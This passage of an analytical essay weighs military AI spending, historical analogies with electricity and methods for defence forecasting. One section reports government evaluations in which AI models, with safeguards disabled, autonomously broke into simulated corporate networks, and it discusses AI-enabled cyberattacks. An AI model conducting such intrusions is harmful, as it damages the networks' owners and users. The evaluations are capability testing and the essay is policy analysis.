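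In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) looked at 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded over the same two years, mainly to see who won them. State-owned defence companies and research institutes led, but many private firms and universities also won contracts. Civilian industry is therefore supplying some of China's military AI, as it does in the United States.

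*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) is the oldest study here and the one that best fits the question of priorities. It identifies 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. The largest group, about a third, was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles. The next largest were for intelligence and surveillance and for predictive maintenance and logistics. The study estimates that the People's Liberation Army was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI.

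On that evidence, the PLA's early purchases were more varied than a fixation on weapons would suggest, and they clearly included logistics. Autonomous vehicles, the largest group, can't all be counted as weapons, because some may carry only cameras or supplies. Counting contracts also gives a small research order the same weight as an order for a fleet of drones. The sample predates the war in Ukraine, which has since taught armies lessons about drones.

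### Britain and Ukraine

Britain put figures on both kinds of use in its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. The government promised more than £1 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web", a network to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027, and planned to spend about £4 billion on drones and other autonomous systems. The targeting web is a mixed use, much like Maven. As in the American request, autonomous systems get the larger sum, but buying thousands of machines would cost more than writing software even if ministers thought the software more important.

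Ukraine spends mostly on its immediate needs. Its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted attack drones in 2025, most of them with little or no AI. Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, serves the whole army but costs far less, so it would rank near the bottom by spending.

### What the figures leave out

Secrecy affects the American and Chinese figures differently. The Pentagon publishes the size of its "AI-enabled deterrence" programme, $2.4 billion, but not its purpose. Even if all of it were for weapons, the weapons share of the $56.5 billion outside infrastructure would rise only from 55 to about 60 per cent. The PLA does not publish its secret contracts, so nobody can make the same calculation for China. Secret work probably includes more intelligence and cyber projects than open work, so the published notices would probably understate support uses. They would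 also miss the most advanced weapons.

The label "AI" is both too broad and too narrow for this comparison. The Pentagon's technology section includes counter-drone defences, which may be guns, nets or jammers. Its space section includes $3.9 billion for a satellite data network that would carry communications for every kind of unit, but the Pentagon does not count this under AI or autonomy. Including the network in the comparison would add more to support spending than the Pace-Setting Projects do.

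Official budget categories can also mislead. The Pentagon put all $53.6 billion of Drone Dominance on a single research and development line, including the $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, so an analyst who added up procurement lines would miss those purchases.

The hardest problem in judging priorities from budgets is that drone spending rises with every machine bought, while another copy of a planning program costs almost nothing. The Army's plan for about 340,000 small drones costs $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each, whereas a 1990 budget would hardly have shown the planning program DART. A weapons-heavy budget can therefore come from a sensible division of labour, and the 2026 figures alone cannot rule that out.

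The evidence is clearer on drone logistics, for which the Pentagon requested substantial funding, and on general AI computing, for which it requested more than for any type of weapon in the technology section. Neither request fits the view that officials think only of weapons. The Senate's draft fits that view better, since it kept 94 per cent of the missile contracts but only 9 per cent of a programme that included drone logistics. However, the senators were choosing between missiles the forces had just used up and a programme about a year old, and their explanatory statement gives more space to steady funding than to the uses of AI.

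## Does the historical pattern carry over to AI?

In 2023 Ding and Dafoe ended their study of electricity with predictions about AI. They thought policymakers and scholars paid too much attention to autonomous weapons, possibly because of popular images of killer robots. They expected larger effects in communications, decision support, intelligence and logistics, though they acknowledged that AI would also improve weapons, as electricity had improved naval gunnery. They warned that these effects would take much longer to arrive than most analysts supposed, perhaps until around the 2050s.

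Michael Horowitz made a similar comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), calling AI closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, submarine or tank. But he was among the analysts who expected AI to transform military power within ten to twenty years.

### Where the effects have fallen

Ding and Dafoe's prediction has held up best for intelligence, mainly because of Maven. Whether that counts in their favour depends on how we classify target-finding. They treat electric fire control as a case of a general technology interacting with weapons, so they would probably classify Maven the same way.

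The other three areas support them less. Planning tools and faster threat warnings look useful, but nobody has published data on their effect, and logistics has lagged the most. Terminal guidance for drones may be one of AI's largest effects so far, and it is at least partly an improvement to the weapon itself.

Ding and Dafoe were describing AI's eventual effects, so a weak start in logistics does not refute their ranking of support above weapons, but it does leave it untested. The ranking is also subject to their own warning that a general-purpose technology's military uses are very hard to foresee this early, and that any attempt to "foreordain" AI's ultimate effects deserves deep scepticism.

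### Goldfarb and Lindsay on data and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a different way to predict where AI will work. According to Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, gives the example of a program that estimates the chance of rain from past weather. A person still has to decide whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella. Easier prediction makes the other parts more valuable, because a forecast is useless without good data and a clear idea of what to do with it.

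In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that war often lacks the reliable data and clear goals that AI needs, because enemies hide and mislead, and commanders disagree about what they are trying to achieve. AI should therefore be better suited to structured support tasks, such as scheduling transport or forecasting when a part will fail, than to command. Their earlier Brookings Institution paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), opens with Clausewitz's warning that no model of war can support a commander at all times.

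Events have supported their conditions more than the ranking of tasks. Being routine was not enough to make military logistics an early success for AI. Targeting moved ahead, probably because drones and satellites provided far better data than military supply records. The Minab school strike also fits the argument, since both the data and the judgement appear to have failed.

### Fast models, slower armed forces

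Ding and Dafoe seem to base their date of around the 2050s on the civilian economy. American factories began adopting electricity widely in the 1920s, which Ding and Dafoe put four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. Four decades from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s gives the early 2050s. But they also hold that military electrification lasted until the Second World War, about 75 years after the dynamo of 1866, and a delay that long would put the end of AI's transformation in the 2080s. They do note some evidence, though, that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time than the last to raise productivity.

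AI models are improving much faster than any earlier technology with military uses. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, counted in the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier it had put the doubling time at eight months. The revision raised the implied yearly gain from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. The measure covers only a narrow set of cyber tasks, and later models beat the faster trend. Kott's measure of weapons, by contrast, takes about fifteen years to double.

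Armed forces have moved more slowly, though they are speeding up. Maven's user base grew roughly fivefold in sixteen months, but it is still only about 3 per cent of the three million people to whom the Pentagon offers commercial AI models. User counts are also weak evidence of whether a headquarters has changed how it works. Economists could track factory electrification by the share of horsepower that came from electricity, but no armed force seems to publish a similar measure for AI.

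Early use of a technology in war is weak evidence that routine use will follow soon. Armies used searchlights in the siege of Paris, four or five years after the first practical dynamo, and Project Maven began about five years after the deep-learning breakthroughs. With electricity, the long delay came between first use and routine use.

But Ding and Dafoe made the stronger claim that other analysts "severely underestimate" how long substantial effects would take. This now looks wrong for target-finding. The analysts they criticised wrote in 2017 and 2018, so a window of ten to twenty years opens in 2027 at the earliest, and American forces were already relying on Maven throughout the air campaign against Iran in early 2026. A delay of decades is still possible for maintenance, supply and most other military work.

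### Four differences from electricity

Ding and Dafoe accept that autonomy, a distinctive feature of some AI systems, limits the comparison with electricity, but they do not pursue the point. Autonomy matters most for the delay. Electrification was slow partly because armed forces lacked skilled people, and an AI agent that can set up software, clean data and write the code that connects systems might supply some of that skill. Autonomy affects the balance between weapons and support much less, because an agent can process spare-parts orders as readily as it can fly a drone.

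A single language model can also do many jobs, such as summarising reports, drafting orders and writing programs, on the day a headquarters gets it. Electricity needed a separate device for each military use, and the telephone, the searchlight and the gun-firing circuit each needed their own inventors and factories. Having one model for many jobs shortens the delay for office work that is already digital. It doesn't weaken the expectation that support uses will matter most, and may strengthen it, because most of what a general model can do without extra equipment is support work.

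The speed of software updates makes less difference than one might expect, because a shortage of equipment was often only a minor cause of past delays. Hegseth's 30-day limit for delivering new models is far shorter than the years a fleet took to fit dynamos. But American captains ignored radios they already had, and faster delivery would not have changed their minds.

Fast copying does weaken another of Ding and Dafoe's conclusions, that general-purpose technologies tend to favour armed forces with strong civilian industry behind them. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Russia in 1914 had no similarly quick way to acquire a telephone industry, so a weaker country today starts much closer to the leaders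 than Russia did. It still needs chips, electricity and engineers to adapt a model, and Ding and Dafoe put more weight on a broad pool of ordinary AI engineers than on star researchers.

AI may also speed up its own development, since models now write software and AI research is largely software work. This differs from earlier technologies partly in degree, because engineers have long used computers to design better chips. Faster research alone would widen the gap between what models can do and what armed forces do with them. It would undermine the historical pattern only if AI also took over the slow work of adoption or produced a capability that needed very little adoption, as offensive cyber operations may.

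### When the general technology does the attacking

Electric weapons needed their own inventions, such as the electrical mine, as well as a general supply of electric power. In a cyberattack, a general-purpose AI model can examine a network, find a weakness, write the program that exploits it and decide what to try next, so nobody has to build a separate weapon. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that these skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

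Cyberattacks are also hard to classify. An intruder who copies war plans is gathering intelligence, which is a support use, while one who shuts down air-defence radars is doing something close to bombing them. The two break-ins may be nearly identical until the last step. Ding and Dafoe's article lists cyber only as a separate technology, alongside drones and AI.

The institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network into which the institute had built a way in. According to the AI Security Institute, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. On 1 December the institute published results from a harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

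| Model | Successful attacks on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for longer. No human helped the models during the attacks. Both Astra models formed and tested their own ideas about the network and built tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its simulations.

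Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test. The institute switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions. The network was smaller than most company networks and had automated defences but no security team, cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, though no login details. The results therefore cannot show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or cause lasting damage on a live network, and a military attack might need to do all three. The institute nevertheless describes the results as a floor on what the models can do.

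A second evaluator, Irregular, also found large gains. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Real attacks have followed more slowly. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin,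 2026) adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. AI had mainly helped them attack faster and at greater scale, rather than with new methods.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders. He cites a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. Defenders need permission to change systems that other people rely on, and a mistaken automatic response can shut down a business, whereas an attacker who fails can try again. If Chismon is right, the organisational delay that slowed every earlier general-purpose technology will mainly affect defenders, and AI-enabled attacks will spread faster than the defences against them.

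AI also finds flaws for defenders, which is a large advantage. The head of the NCSC said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Manufacturers may therefore repair flaws that an armed force has been keeping secret for a war. The force would also have to choose its targets, time the attack to suit other operations and judge whether it had worked, so some of the usual delay would remain. War on the Rocks expects AI-driven cyberattacks in the opening phase of a future war, but so far no public evidence shows that such attacks have decided anything in a war.

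Offensive cyber operations are the strongest exception to Ding and Dafoe's pattern if they count as a weapons use, because the capability arrived early, as a side effect of general progress and with few complementary innovations. If they count as mixed, they belong with Maven in the category that already includes most of AI's large effects.

### A sudden decisive weapon

Some analysts think the historical pattern is a poor guide to AI because the most important case may be a rare exception to it. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine that an AI company could suddenly supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of humans. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Artificial general intelligence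 here means a theoretical system that outperforms human abilities. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mitre describing the first problem as "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". Mitre and Predd's example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind.

The argument is that even a small chance of such a weapon justifies some preparation, because a country that waited for proof might have no time left to respond. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly argues that policymakers should compare strategies before AI's path becomes clear, because nobody can know that path in advance.

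Mitre and Predd accept that few weapons in history have been suddenly decisive. They describe nuclear weapons as a rare exception and say that an institution's capacity to adopt a breakthrough has usually mattered more than achieving it first. The second problem they describe is a slower shift in power as armed forces adopt AI at scale, which is close to Ding and Dafoe's view. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of fission, so an exception can arrive quickly. But fission was a narrow technology, which makes it a weak precedent for AI.

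Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to bring uncertainty and organisational friction to war, and people to become more important. Their own conditions for AI to work well suggest that this expectation is most likely to fail in attacks on computer networks, where data are plentiful, the attacker learns at once whether an attempt has worked, and the goal of gaining access is clear. Deciding to stake a war on such an attack would still require judgement, and that judgement would be hard because nobody can rehearse a disabling strike on the enemy's real networks without risking discovery.

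British planners in the 1930s wrongly expected a knockout blow from the air. Their shelters saved lives anyway, but the bomber force Britain built on the same theory disappointed its advocates in the first years of the war. Mitre's argument is therefore a stronger reason to strengthen and monitor one's own networks than to bet on striking first.

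## How should a defence establishment forecast and prioritise AI?

Defence establishments have tried most parts of a sound forecasting procedure, though usually one at a time. The procedure below has seven steps: list functions, write dated statements, forecast what each device depends on, count omissions, revise on a schedule, run field trials, and bring in outside reviewers. It focuses on omissions because ordinary scoring misses them.

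### List functions before technologies

It is better for planners to start from the jobs an armed force has to do, such as striking targets, gathering intelligence, communicating, supplying units and repairing equipment, and ask what AI could change in each. Planners who start from a list of technologies often stop at the most obvious use of each one. If they list the jobs instead, it is hard to overlook that they have no ideas for repair.

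In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, O'Hanlon argues that grading a fixed list of technologies discourages forecasters from cherry-picking the most exciting ones. His new list adds ten technologies, including AI and offensive cyber operations, to the original 29. But he groups them under sensors, computers and communications, platforms, and weapons. The list covers supply only indirectly, through items such as fuels and 3D printing, and has no entry for repair.

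A list of functions can also fail. A busy staff may fill the logistics row with a token entry, or put a system like Maven wherever it helps their case. Systems with mixed uses should therefore appear in both rows, marked to prevent double counting. For each row, staff should also ask what an enemy could do with the same technology. Asking this might have alerted planners to wireless interception before 1914 and cyber vulnerability in 2000.

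### Write statements that someone can check

Kott and Perconti had to leave out some well-known forecasts when they scored predictions about 2020. One from 1992 gave no date for its predictions, and another was too broad to score. Even for the 81 statements they kept, the assessors sometimes had to guess which features the forecaster had in mind.

They point out that a technology forecast can refer to a component, a complete system, or a capability that the system gives its users. For AI in vehicle repair, these might be:

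- Component: by the end of 2028, a model will predict at least 70 per cent of lorry gearbox failures a week ahead in a test on army data.
- System: by the end of 2029, three battalions will use the model in routine service.
- Capability: by the end of 2031, those battalions will have a fifth fewer lorries out of action than similar battalions without it.

All three could come true, or only the first. Each statement also needs a probability and a named person who will judge it.

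Experts seldom forecast this way unless someone asks them to. *Assessing the Accuracy of Norwegian Expert Predictions on the War in Ukraine*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), examined 173 predictions that ten experts made in the media. The experts used words such as "probable" instead of numbers. The outcome they thought most likely happened more than four times in five, but they had chosen which questions to answer. A ministry that lets its staff choose their own questions will probably get a similar score, but with many safe predictions and few about the decisions it has to make.

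### Forecast the data, training and doctrine

O'Hanlon concluded that his hardest task was predicting how military organisations would respond to new technology. Forecasters should therefore write a separate forecast for each complementary innovation a technology needs. Besides sensors, predictive maintenance needs consistent repair records, enough mechanics, and a rule that lets units order a part before the old one breaks.

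Suppose planners think there is an 80 per cent chance that the software will work, 70 per cent that the data will be ready, and 50 per cent that the rule will change. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 per cent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the chance could be higher, but never above 50 per cent, the chance of the least likely requirement. Planners who considered only the software would put the chance at 80 per cent.

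Planners can check such estimates against the outcomes of similar projects, a method called reference class forecasting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Provision of External Support to Project Data Analytics* (2022) sought a contractor to apply it to at least 100 projects, with the stated aim of preventing the approval of "overly optimistic projects". The forecast's accuracy depends on which comparisons planners choose. Electricity suggests that military adoption takes decades, but Maven went from launch to impressive exercise results in about five years. Planners should publish the list of past projects they used so that others can challenge it.

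### Count what the forecasts missed

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that were correct. The omission rate is the share of important developments that nobody forecast.

A hypothetical defence ministry makes 40 forecasts in 2026 about what AI will do in war by 2031, and sorts them into four functions. In 2031 one panel marks the forecasts. A second panel, which has not seen them, lists the AI developments that mattered in each function. The ministry then checks which of those developments appeared in at least one forecast.

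| Function | Forecasts | Correct | Accuracy | Important developments | Missed | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 18 | 9 | 50% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Intelligence | 10 | 7 | 70% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Communications and command | 8 | 6 | 75% | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Logistics | 4 | 4 | 100% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All | 40 | 26 | 65% | 34 | 17 | 50% |

A ministry that promoted people for accuracy would promote the logistics team, which got a perfect score by making four safe forecasts. Two of them described something important, but the team missed eight other developments, such as an enemy quietly corrupting the army's stock records. The strike team was wrong half the time, but its many bold forecasts covered six of the eight developments that mattered.

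If the ministry had left logistics off its list, its overall omission rate would have been 9 out of 24, or about 38 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. The rate would have looked better only because nobody was checking the function with the most omissions. The list of functions therefore has to be set first and stay fixed.

A team can lower its omission rate by predicting everything, so the ministry has to report the false-alarm rate as well. The counts are also small, and one more successful forecast would change the logistics omission rate by ten points. The hardest part is deciding which developments were important. A panel of pilots may not notice that repairs got faster, so the panel needs members from every function.

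The closest precedent is O'Hanlon's public list of his own forecasting misses. A ministry can start before 2031 by asking each year which important developments none of its forecasts mentioned.

### Revise often

The best evidence on revising forecasts comes from a tournament that the US intelligence services' research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world politics and could change them at any time. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) covers 515 of the volunteers and 481 questions.

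For a yes-or-no question, the tournament's error score was 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be right. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5, and a confident wrong answer scores 2. Using this score, the researchers estimated the average error for different kinds of forecaster:

| Kind of forecaster | Estimated error |
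|---|---|
| Average | 0.36 |
| Revised rarely, about 1.1 forecasts per question | 0.39 |
| Revised often, about 2.8 forecasts per question | 0.33 |
| Made large changes, about 31 percentage points | 0.39 |
| Made small changes, about 10 percentage points | 0.33 |

Improving from 0.39 to 0.33 is roughly equivalent to consistently assigning the right answer a probability of 59 per cent instead of 56 per cent. That gain is worth having, but it is too small to turn a bad plan into a good one.

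Making small changes and revising often seem to help for different reasons. People who made small changes were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who revised often started no better than others but improved as news came in. Recalculating the forecasts with every change made 20 to 30 per cent larger reduced the average error by only 0.3 per cent. Telling staff to make smaller changes would therefore probably achieve little, whereas asking them to revise more often might help. These are correlations, though, and people who revised often may have improved because they were keener.

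The evidence on training is stronger because the organisers assigned forecasters to it at random. About an hour of instruction, including how to start a forecast from the frequency of similar past events, made forecasters 8 to 10 per cent more accurate.

FFI (2022) ran a similar tournament in Norway from 2017 to 2020, with 1,375 participants and 240 questions on subjects such as Russian military activity and defence spending. Participants could forecast only in the first week after a question appeared, which FFI considers closer to how defence planners work. They were significantly less accurate than the American tournament's forecasters, mainly because they could not revise their forecasts and had no training or teams. But the best forecasters in both tournaments were about equally accurate on forecasts made at the same stage. Choosing good forecasters may therefore matter as much as training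 them.

All this evidence covers short periods. Half the American questions closed within 81 days, while a ministry buying AI needs to look several years ahead. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, 284 experts struggled to do better than guessing on questions three to five years ahead. The best available method is to forecast signs that should appear within months if the long-term forecast is right. If software is to manage ammunition supply by 2031, for example, at least one division should have its stock records in one format by next summer. Nobody has shown that forecasting such signs well leads to a good forecast for 2031.

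Some officials have reacted by giving up long forecasts. David Meyer, a US Army futures official, told a 2025 conference that the days of "glossy books with visions of the US Army in 2048" were over (Shephard Media, *Modular and attritable equipment must be a priority*, 2025). But data centres and specialist careers take many years to build, so planners have to guess what the army will need them for. A rough forecast revised every three months would be more useful than a polished one or none.

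Scheduled reviews can turn into rubber-stamping. In the American tournament, people who often re-entered the same probability did slightly worse. Lin suggests giving reviews consequences by setting points at which a programme must either show that its technology has matured or stop. Spending would rise in stages as the evidence improved.

### What governments have done with forecasting tournaments

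Britain has run an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, since April 2020. By its first anniversary, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. They could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. Earlier American efforts had failed for bureaucratic reasons. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that besides building a platform, agencies had to choose good questions and get the answers to decision-makers.

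In 2023 the British tournament and an American government-backed platform agreed to ask both groups of forecasters the same questions about critical science and technology (INFER (2023)). This is the closest precedent for a government tournament on military AI. Most of the better-known questions, however, are about events, such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a certain date.

Defence use of crowd forecasting grew in 2025. The Swedish Defence Research Agency launched Glimt, a public platform developed with Ukraine (Nordic Defence Sector). According to France 24's account in Slashdot's *Sweden's Crowd-Forecasting Platform 'Glimt' Helps Ukraine Make Wartime Predictions*, Glimt had 20,000 registered users, averaged 500 forecasters per question and gave more weight to reliable forecasters. The account gives no figures for Glimt's accuracy. In March 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative,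 Glimt and the forecasting site Metaculus put the same questions about a ceasefire in Ukraine to their separate communities to compare the answers.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) proposes adding probabilities to methods that American intelligence analysts already use, such as scenarios and red teams, which argue an opponent's side. This might avoid the resistance that defeated earlier efforts, but the paper does not test it. To help set priorities in AI, forecasting tournaments would also need questions that a budget officer has asked, such as whether a given planning tool will halve the time it takes to write a flight schedule.

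### Run field trials, and let outsiders judge them

Lin describes a perimeter-security system trained to recognise how people walk. A squad of US marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding up a small tree, and somersaulting for more than 1,000 feet. A test in which everybody walked normally would not have revealed the problem.

Sweden's defence research agency developed a language model for planning under time pressure and tested it with officers in two studies totalling 71 participants. The researchers concluded that it could support tactical planning but had several limitations (Nordic Defence Sector). They used surveys, observation and group interviews, which are good for finding faults but much weaker for showing whether the software produced better plans.

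A stronger trial would randomly assign units to use either the new tool or the best existing method, then give them all the same task against an opposing team allowed to break the exercise's rules. It would also count all the labour, including that of contractors' engineers, because a tool that works only when its makers are present is not ready. For drones, the existing method would include fibre-optic models. Trials like this cost more and take longer, and an enemy may adapt before they finish, so they make most sense before a large purchase.

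People who run a programme are badly placed to judge its trial. Lin cites a RAND study of Future Combat Systems, whose managers felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. He recommends independent technical reviews and red teams, starting early. The Butt Report was an independent review of British bombing in 1941. But reviewers can be ignored. The American services left several of the auditors' recommendations on predictive maintenance open for years. Requiring a written answer to each finding before the next payment would make findings harder to ignore.

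### From forecasts to priorities

Planners need to ask what an extra unit of money, staff or data would add in each function, compared with the best existing method. Even if AI is forecast to transform intelligence, the next million dollars may add more elsewhere. Planners need to consider each resource separately, because money often cannot buy the staff or data a function lacks. The table applies these questions to American evidence from earlier sections, and the answers are judgements.

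| Function | More money for equipment | More staff | More or better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Probably a small gain where Maven is already in use and shells are short | A large gain if they check old intelligence before a strike | A large gain from up-to-date target records |
| Repairing aircraft | A small gain where units have sensors but ignore the forecasts | Probably the largest gain, since mechanics are overworked | A moderate gain from recording which forecasts proved right |
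| Supplying ammunition | A small gain until stock records improve | A moderate gain from people who clean up the records | Probably the largest gain |

The planner funds the use of AI with the largest gain for its cost, then reassesses the remaining uses. Funding one use affects the value of the others. Better ammunition forecasts, for example, are worth more to an army that finds targets quickly.

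Most of the budget may still go to weapons, as long as planners can show that spending more of it on support would have added less.

A high omission rate means that planners know little about a function, so their estimates of gain there are unreliable. They should fund many small trials in that function before making a large purchase. The local experiments that Lin recommends would serve this purpose.

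### Measures, secrecy and urgency

There are few good measures of what support is worth, and this limits the table above. An air force can count the targets it hit, but it cannot easily count the aircraft that an earlier warning saved. Armed forces have also made little effort to measure support. Nobody published a calculation of what DART saved, for instance. They could run the same exercise with and without a tool and record how many more missions the force flies or how many more vehicles it keeps running, though this would not show what happens against a real enemy. Connable argues that better data are available for land warfare and draws on a new database of ground battles. A similar record of supply failures would help planners value logistics.

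Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to outside review. Kott and Perconti's assessors used only public sources and did not find this a significant handicap, but the researchers had already removed statements about technologies too sensitive to judge that way. Secret programmes need outside reviewers with security clearance, such as auditors or scientists from another department, though people in small cleared groups tend to know one another, which weakens their independence. A ministry could also seal its secret forecasts and later publish only the scores for each function.

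Secrecy also rules out letting staff bet on forecasts. In October 2026 Hegseth barred military and Pentagon personnel from using non-public government information to bet, including on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth warns troops against using military information for gambling, prediction market bets*, quotes his warning that "Our enemies watch movements in these markets". Hegseth also argued that a logistician who has bet on the date of a strike has an interest in that date. An armed force loses little by avoiding markets, because it can poll its staff instead. Atanasov and colleagues note earlier research in which asking people for probabilities, and giving more weight to those with good records, beat prediction markets. An internal poll needs no betting and can stay on a classified network.

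Every step is harder in wartime, because commanders want more of whatever they can see working and nobody will wait five years for an omission rate. Urgency seems to direct effort towards whatever problems commanders are complaining about, and these do not always concern weapons. The crisis over Kuwait, for example, produced DART, a logistics tool. In wartime the procedure can therefore shrink to a single page that lists each function, its worst current shortage and the date it was last checked. Logistics and communications officers should have the right to add complaints to that page, because commanders may not see shortages in those areas until units stop moving.
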